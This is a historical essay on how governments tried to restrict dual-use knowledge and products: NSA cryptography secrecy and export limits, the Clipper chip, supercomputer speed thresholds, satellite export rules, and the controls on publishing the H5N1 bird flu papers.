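In the spring of 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device. His university complained publicly, and Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported in June that the government had lifted the order the week before. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) writes that the university's patent managers never used the formal remedies, and credits steps taken by the campus administration with getting the order lifted.

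Carl Nicolai and three partners invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. It cost about $100, far less than its competitors. According to Time, the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, but they refused both.

The NSA was divided about what to do next, according to its declassified account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research directorate and the branch that protects American communications both opposed secrecy. One senior official wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepts foreign communications wanted a secrecy order, and the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". The government later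 withdrew this order too. Inman reasoned much as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case a year later, but the danger was far smaller and the agency's own specialists had told him that secrecy would not work.

Inman had taken over the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He visited Stanford and Berkeley to find out why academics cared about ciphers, since he knew of few buyers other than governments and drug dealers. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. An internal panel gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The agency's history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

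That left the NSA to seek researchers' cooperation. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group, which proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. The arrangement began in 1980, and the NSA asked for only a few changes. The National Research Council found no lasting harm to research. It described the arrangement as still in effect in 1996, whereas Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it broke down after about a decade because people had found so many uses for cryptography. The arrangement resembled Gregory Breit's voluntary scheme for fission papers in 1940, although there was no war to persuade authors to take part.

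The agency had more success using money and technical standards, which did not require it to silence anyone. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, but let through one from Ronald Rivest because the wording was too general to look threatening. Rivest used the money to help create RSA, which became one of the main public-key systems on the internet. The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the government recommended to business from 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Some of the agency's other changes strengthened DES against a method of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

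### The 40-bit limit

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to products. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, identified two purposes of the licensing rules. The rules were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government see and influence what American companies were building, since any firm that wanted to export had to explain its product first.

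In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's looser one. Stronger products generally needed a licence from the State Department, which had no deadline and whose decisions courts could not review. Commerce had to decide within 120 days. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms could usually get permission for stronger encryption, but 40 bits was the practical limit for software sold to the general public abroad.

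The Council could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. The terms also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs used to exchange their 40-bit keys. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for one on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every key would take about 15 days. On average a search succeeds halfway through, and the student found the key in eight days.

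A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so the number of possible keys doubles 88 times. The same computer would need about 13 trillion trillion years to try them all. A billion such computers would still need 13 quadrillion years, nearly a million times the age of the universe. Encrypting with the longer key takes a legitimate user hardly any extra effort. The 40-bit limit therefore did almost nothing to reduce the cost of the software, but it let a student read messages that nobody could have read by guessing a 128-bit key.

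The export rules weakened the encryption Americans used at home, even though they did not restrict it. Netscape sold its web browser in shops with 128-bit encryption and offered a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier to get. Other firms shipped one weak product everywhere to avoid the cost of marketing, supporting and maintaining a second version. Distributors of Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid trouble, even though the law was more lenient towards products that only checked identity.

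### The Clipper chip

Export rules could not stop Americans from encrypting calls to one another. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES, and officials feared that wiretaps would pick up only noise. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone microchip that used Skipjack, a classified cipher stronger than DES. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between the Commerce Department's standards agency and the Treasury. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials planned to order so many that it would become the standard.

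*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) counts only two favourable responses among the 320 that the standards agency received. Privacy groups objected to giving the government everyone's keys, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones it could tap. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held. The administration's best answer was that ordinary criminals use whatever the shops sell, so a convenient standard would preserve many wiretaps even if careful targets avoided it.

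The government adopted the standard for voluntary use in February 1994. That year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable the part that let investigators in while keeping the strong encryption. Few buyers wanted the chip after that, but the administration kept trying to get access to encryption keys. It offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if private agents approved by the government held copies of the keys. The administration was now using export controls as a bargaining tool in a domestic argument about wiretapping, which gave privacy groups and software companies a reason to fight both policies together.

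### From munition to ordinary software

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, but exempted it from one of the department's usual requirements. Commerce normally had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the target of a control could get a comparable item from another source. Clinton's order waived this for encryption, saying that public discussion of the question would expose secrets. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. That summer, less than two years after the order, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, showing that 56-bit products were no longer secure.

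In September 1999 the White House dropped its limits on key length for retail products, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. A company could sell such products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. The government still barred sales to a handful of states it accused of sponsoring terrorism. People who published source code, the human-readable form of a program, only had to notify the government.

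### Why the controls fell

Critics of the export controls relied heavily on the argument that encryption was already available abroad. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and thought the foreign ones were about as good as the American ones. The National Research Council was more sceptical. The company had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products, and the Council found serious flaws just by reading the brochures. One British program accepted a key of a single character. A separate study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor or browser, with encryption built in. Foreign products were a real alternative for a government or large bank willing to make the effort, but they had not yet replaced Microsoft's software on ordinary office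 computers.

The export controls were more vulnerable than the nuclear secrecy law of 1946 because they hurt an industry that could lose customers. American information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad, and 26 of the largest computer firms had already opposed Clipper. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes how Microsoft and others forced the NSA to defend its policy in public, which it had rarely had to do before.

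Even the joint study by Commerce and the NSA, whose sponsors had reason to play down the damage, accepted that export controls were losing companies business. It reported that some companies expected stronger encryption to raise their exports "by orders of magnitude". In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank that worked on American competitiveness, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The range was wide, and nobody could check the forecast because the government lifted most of the controls less than two years into the period.

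In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations. The message was a mock order to Netscape's online shop, with an invented customer's name and address. Officials had presented strong encryption as a threat to national security, but people who wanted to shop online could now see a danger in weak encryption. Members of both parties introduced bills to loosen the rules.

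Allies did not help either. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and growth and probably ineffective. American controls could delay the spread of encryption only while foreign companies did not supply it, and the United States had no agreement to stop them.

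### Source code as speech

Officials applying the export rules also drew an odd distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with pages of source code. The State Department said he could send the book anywhere, but it classified a disk containing the same code as a munition. Karn sued, and lost in 1996.

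Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, and the government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the First Amendment protects it. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review, much the same features that made export control quick and convenient for the government.

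*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the May ruling, and the government then changed its rules before the court decided anything. *Junger v. Daley* is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In April 2000 another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. It did not strike down the rules, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new regulations.

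The dates also show that the courts deserve only limited credit for ending the controls. *Junger* came three months after the liberalization and cannot have caused it. The *Bernstein* ruling, four months before the White House announcement, probably added to the pressure, but industry and Congress had already been pushing for looser controls for years.

### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Export-grade encryption remained in use long after the government stopped requiring it. In the 1990s, web servers had to support the weak modes to communicate with exported browsers. Many operators never switched these modes off, partly because an unused option seemed harmless.

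In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening exchange so that the site offered a 512-bit export key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. Keys at the 512-bit export limit had been a serious obstacle to private attackers in 1992, but by 2015 anyone could break one in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. University of Michigan scans at the time of the announcement found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

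Two months later, another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, so after a single week of calculation an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

Nobody has publicly traced a major theft to either flaw, and careless programming made both worse. But the weak modes existed only because of the export rules. Those rules were meant to keep foreign governments' messages readable, but they still left ordinary shoppers and website owners vulnerable fifteen years after officials abandoned them.

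### Was the delay worth having?

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to read foreign messages would shrink in the long run, and they defended the controls as a way to delay that. On this view, listing foreign ciphers does not rebut the case for controls, because each year that most foreign traffic stayed readable was a gain.

The Council partly agreed, concluding that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American products accounted for more than half of world sales in information technology, few foreign firms offered anything as convenient, and the rules had clearly reduced American sales of strong encryption. Busy people tend to use the encryption that comes with their software, so a limit on Microsoft and Netscape could affect millions of users even if anyone who searched could find better programs.

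It is harder to know how much of the delay the controls caused. The Council pointed out that Americans, who could legally buy strong encryption, were not using it much either. Inman later recalled that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared because, outside governments, "there was no demand". If he was right, public indifference caused much of the delay. The controls were also least effective against the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were already unbreakable in practice. The amount of useful intelligence gathered from other targets is still secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the controls' main benefit against their drawbacks.

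The Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them, and making 56-bit products easy to export. It also held that the country could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, although 13 of its 16 committee members had received security clearances and secret briefings. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, when its defensive branch was working to make civilian networks more secure. Inman changed his mind too. After hackers stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the academics could make their ciphers available to protect American companies.

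## Fast computers and satellites: limits that technology overtook

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was a fixed number, while computers kept getting faster. The American government put the same kind of limit on the speed of exported computers, and raised it nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002.

Computer controls began with CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which Western governments set up in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. The committee met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods, and could stop a member from exporting them. It listed computers because armies and intelligence agencies used them to design weapons, break codes and direct battles. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) points out that how much a fast computer helps a nuclear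 weapons program depends on whether the country has test data. Physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, but a country that has already tested nuclear weapons can feed the results into a simulation, which lets it skip some tests and hide its progress. A country without test data gains much less.

Early controls were simple because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them. Japan, the other main producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with Washington. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the "woeful state" of Soviet technology after the Soviet Union collapsed as evidence of CoCom's effect, although central planning would probably have held Soviet computing back anyway. After the collapse, CoCom's members could not agree on which countries to restrict, and the committee closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996,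 is voluntary. No member can veto another's exports, and a member may sell a product that another has refused to sell.

### Measuring a computer's speed

From 1991 the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An exporter took the highest number of calculations each processor could perform in a second and multiplied it by 1/3 + bits/96, where "bits" is the number of bits in each calculation. A 64-bit calculation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. Four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore had a combined rating of 1,000 + (3 × 750) = 3,250 MTOPS.

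The result measured raw speed. The General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), Congress's audit agency, warned that the result did not show how well a given machine would perform a given task. A processor can have a high rating and still be slow if it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration sorted every country into four tiers, set out in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Tier 1 held close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe, which could buy any computer without an individual licence. Buyers in Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers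 above 2,000. Tier 4 held states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

Officials explained these numbers by saying that they expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and that they had found a significant number of strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above. The civilian limit for Tier 3 therefore matched the performance they expected to be widely available and was a little below the level they considered dangerous.

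### Congress asks for notice

The tier system relied on exporters to know who their customers were. After the US government refused several sales to Russian nuclear laboratories, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. It installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute. GAO reported that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

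Congress had already tightened the rules in its defence law for fiscal 1998, passed in November 1997. An exporter now had to notify Commerce before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a licence. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

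The table's Tier 3 limits come from Commerce Department rules and the department's later summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), except for the February 2000 and March 2002 figures, which come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date | Licence needed above (civilian buyers, Tier 3) | Advance notice needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | No such duty |
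| 18 November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from 23 January 2000 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 12,500 from 14 August 2000 |
| 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from 26 February 2001 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from 20 March 2001 |
| 5 March 2002 | 190,000 | Same as the licence limit |
| 24 April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Same as the licence limit |

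Apple released the Power Mac G4 desktop computer on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie lists the 450 MHz version at 2,775 MTOPS, well above the notice level. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, boasted that the government had "classified" it as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine.

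Steve Jobs exaggerated the export restrictions on Apple's G4 desktop computer. The Commerce Department had deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations in 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) required a licence to sell a G4 to a military customer in China, but let Apple sell one to a civilian customer there if it gave notice and none of four government departments objected. The President had asked to raise the performance level above which notice was required five weeks before Apple released the G4, but the waiting period for that change lasted until 23 January 2000. Nine days later, the administration announced the next increase.

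### Clusters of cheap machines

A limit on single computers also depended on buyers needing one very fast machine to get great speed. By the late 1990s, they could instead link many slow, ordinary computers with ordinary network equipment and software that anyone could download. To simulate the air flowing over a wing, for example, a program divides the space around the wing into blocks and assigns each computer the calculation for one block. The computers exchange results along the edges of the blocks and repeat the calculation.

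In May 1999 an advisory committee told the US Commerce Department that people had linked computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The limit for civilian users in Tier 3 countries was then 7,000. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them had a combined peak near 70,000. None of the twenty machines needed a licence, and linking them added only 10 to 30% to their cost. A computing centre in India that the department had blacklisted over suspected links to weapons programmes was advertising its own cluster design. The Livermore weapons laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

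Clusters could not fully replace purpose-built parallel computers. Livermore found that they performed at most about a third as well as the best of those machines. Staff at Los Alamos said that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems cannot be divided into pieces, and some battlefield calculations are too urgent to allow for network delays. Export controls could still keep a country from solving those problems, but the MTOPS formula did not single out the computers best suited to them.

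### What the auditors found

The 1998 defence law required the President, before raising the notice level, to give Congress a report on how far other countries could supply computers of the new speed. The report also had to describe every potential military use of such computers and assess how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate.

Officials chose the 28,000 MTOPS limit because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine in early 2001. Their August 2000 report to Congress justifying the limit mentioned 22 military uses, while a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 that ran on computers up to that speed. The report also suggested that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries could not put fast computers to military use, but the study, which officials had relied on, said the government lacked the information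 to judge this.

The rise to 190,000 MTOPS was based on a forecast that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO (2002) contacted the ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce's regulations provided a formal test of foreign availability, which asked whether foreign items were good enough and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective, but Commerce did not carry it out. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for such studies. Defense officials said that the choice of number was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control.

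Commerce rejected the criticism, saying it had consulted other departments and studied the world market. The State Department admitted gaps in the report but said clusters had made control impossible anyway. GAO replied that a Defense Department analysis had found clusters inferior to stand-alone machines, and argued that looser limits would save Russia and China from having to build clusters. Two years earlier, however, GAO itself had concluded that clusters had made the controls ineffective. The two findings could both be true, since clusters may match stand-alone machines on some calculations but not others, but a single limit for all computers could not reflect that difference.

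American firms had little money at stake in the 2002 increase. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved all but one. The unilateral increase annoyed allies, whose own limits stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials feared it would make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

### A limit that could last

In 2006 the Wassenaar countries replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic. An exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The exporter then adds the results for all the processors to get the computer's rating in weighted teraflops.

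The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives examples of how computers were rated. An ordinary server processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and produced two results per cycle, so its rating was 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.00156. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors, joined by Cray's own network, was rated at about 1.6, more than twice the new limit of 0.75. The same 1,024 processors in four-processor servers joined by standard Ethernet cables were rated at only 0.00624, and adding more servers did not change the rating. With the new formula, the government stopped trying to control such clusters and concentrated on specialized machines that few companies could make.

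The 0.75 figure had better support than earlier limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials examined which computers the Defense and Energy Departments bought and used. They also considered Chinese clusters that had already appeared on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. This tied the limit to military work and checked it against foreign availability, as GAO had been asking.

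A numerical limit also needs a rule for revising it as products improve. In 1996 officials wanted a policy that would work for 18 to 24 months, but the next increase in the limit came after three and a half years. Sandia National Laboratory proposed an index that would set the limit at a multiple of the speed of whatever processor was in mass production. Others suggested tying the limit to a rank on the list of the 500 fastest computers. Under either method, Apple would not have had to wait. A government official objected, telling GAO that an index based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

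That objection matters because the computing power needed for dangerous uses did not rise as commercial computers got faster. In 1996 officials judged that many of these uses needed 10,000 MTOPS or more. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency still thought that machines in that range would be of significant use to Chinese weapon designers, but by then the limit was 85,000 MTOPS. The government had quietly given up on preventing some of these uses and never gave Congress a proper account of the possible consequences. A revision rule can keep a limit enforceable, but only a separate study of the dangerous uses can show whether the limit still prevents any of them. The same difficulty arose with later formulas for AI chips and AI training.

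### Satellites on the munitions list

Congress set no performance limit for commercial satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch, killing at least six people. Insurers wanted an independent review, and a committee led by Loral gave its findings to the Chinese. Hughes, another American manufacturer, had advised China after earlier failures. Space rockets and long-range missiles use similar technology, so critics accused both firms of helping China's military. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's claims, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

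In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. That October, before the committee had reported, Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. This put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A European company that used one American part in a satellite now needed US permission to send it abroad. The alleged leak had come from advice to Chinese rocket engineers, but the new rule also covered a satellite sold to Canada and launched from French Guiana.

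European firms responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, sold "ITAR-free" satellites that customers could launch on Chinese rockets. One of them, Chinasat 6B, was launched on a Long March rocket in 2007. The European Space Agency also funded work on European replacements for American components. The rule had given foreign companies a reason to develop alternatives to American technology, and the availability of such alternatives weakens an export control.

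Ryan Zelnio calculated in *The Effects of Export Control on the Space Industry* (2006) that American firms' share of the commercial satellite market fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to about 50% afterwards. A 2007 survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment: U.S. Space Industry*, put lost foreign sales at about $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated in *Competing for Space* (2012) that the rule had cost them $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, more than three times the survey's annual figure when averaged per year.

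The rule's cost is uncertain because much else changed at the same time. Demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001. European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies, and the weak euro made their products cheaper. Boeing had trouble with faulty solar panels on one of its main models. Customers worldwide ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares substantially. Loral's satellite business was again among the leading builders by about 2010, while the rule still applied. The survey is better evidence than the fall in market share because firms reported which sales they had lost to export controls, though they had an interest in giving a high figure. The growth of ITAR-free satellites is the clearest sign that the rule itself drove some customers away.

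The satellite rule was also unusually hard to correct. Presidents had raised the computer limits by sending reports to Congress, but only a new law could take satellites off the munitions list. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce's control, and in January 2013 Congress restored the President's power to move them. New rules in 2014 transferred most commercial satellites and many parts to Commerce, while the State Department kept military satellites and the most capable imaging ones. Thales Alenia had already dropped its ITAR-free satellite line in 2013, after American officials found that ITAR covered some of its components. Congress kept the ban on sending satellites to China, including for launch.

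## The bird flu papers: research held back for what readers might do

In 2011 and 2012 the American and Dutch governments tried to control two unpublished scientific papers on bird flu because they feared what a reader might make with them. Papers are harder for customs officers to stop than computers or satellites.

The papers were about H5N1, a strain of bird flu that began devastating bird populations in 1997. It rarely infected people, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, convened a panel that made this question a research priority. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, NIH then commissioned several projects,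 including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo. By 2011 both teams had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems are similar to ours. The American government had therefore requested and funded the experiments whose results it wanted to hold back.

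### Advice to leave out the details

That autumn US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises on research others could misuse, to review the drafts the teams had sent to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, a 2013 ethics article, the board's concern was whether "malevolent individuals, organizations, or governments" could use the knowledge to build a virus deadlier than the 1918 flu. In December it advised the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work.

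The board had no legal power over the journals or the scientists, and biology had no equivalent of restricted data. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that Fouchier's team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, pointed out that the altered virus was sensitive to antiviral drugs and some candidate vaccines, and that the details might speed up work on treatments.

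Officials planned to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, but American export controls were an obstacle. Openly published research is exempt from those controls. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a 2018 paper on a later virus controversy, explains that if the details stayed unpublished, an American scientist would need a licence even to discuss them with a foreign colleague. The plan could therefore have kept the details from health officials in the countries where H5N1 was infecting people. The World Health Organization also feared that the research could undermine a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them.

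In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, much as geneticists had held back some of their own work around the 1975 Asilomar conference. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause lasted a year.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to examine revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records unanimous support for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's, subject to further scientific revision. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) lists what the board had considered: clearer manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. The board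 concluded that the results would directly help flu surveillance. Outsiders could not check the unpublished data or the security information, so it is hard to tell whether the board saw less danger on a second reading or decided that withholding would not work. Both papers appeared later in 2012.

### A licence to send a manuscript

The Dutch government had more legal power than the American board but had not expected to use it. The American debate took the government by surprise, and officials saw an export licence as "the only instrument available", according to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva posted by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). European Union rules required a licence to export dangerous flu viruses or the related technical data. The government interpreted these rules to mean that Fouchier would be exporting such data if he sent his manuscript to *Science*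 in Washington.

The rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain. Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), an opinion piece on a blog, quotes the rules as defining basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A Dutch official said a detailed analysis had convinced the government that the basic research exemption did not apply. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier's reply that, for a scientific manuscript, "We simply will never apply for an export permit". Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April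 2012.

Erasmus sued anyway, to establish that scientists do not need the state's permission to publish. It argued that the work was basic research, because Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 might spread among mammals, and that his methods were already well known. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal", which therefore went beyond basic research.

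The exemption put Fouchier in an awkward position. He had defended the experiment partly by its practical benefits for surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and the American board had cleared the paper because the results were useful. The more convincingly he made that case, the less his work resembled research without a practical aim. The court's test is also hard to apply. Nearly every laboratory experiment aims to produce some result, and if that counts as a practical goal, very little experimental biology is basic research. If the test is instead whether the scientist wants to understand nature, the exemption covers almost anything a university does, including work with obvious military uses. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* finds the exemption contentious in both European and American law.

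In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling, reasoning that the lower court had nothing to decide because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the dispute ended without a higher court ruling on the main question. A Dutch scientist who wants an answer would probably have to be refused a licence first, or publish without applying and risk prosecution. The licence requirement delayed Fouchier's paper, but the paper was published in full.

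### Control through grants

American officials could more easily decide which experiments to pay for. In February 2013 the health department began reviewing proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and set seven conditions for funding them. Epstein considers the first the most important. It required that the altered virus be one that natural evolution could produce. If nature was very unlikely to produce it, the research would prepare the world for a disease likely to come only from a laboratory.

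Accidents led to the next restriction. In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, although none of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

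The pause was meant to last until the government had a policy for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of proposals to enhance pathogens likely to cause a pandemic. This followed two symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and a report from the biosecurity board. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that merged this review with older rules on research open to misuse, and gave agencies a year to prepare. Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping the condition about natural evolution.

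On 5 May 2025, just as the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until then. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. In June, NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and suspended the rest. The White House missed its September deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and published the replacement on 20 July 2026.

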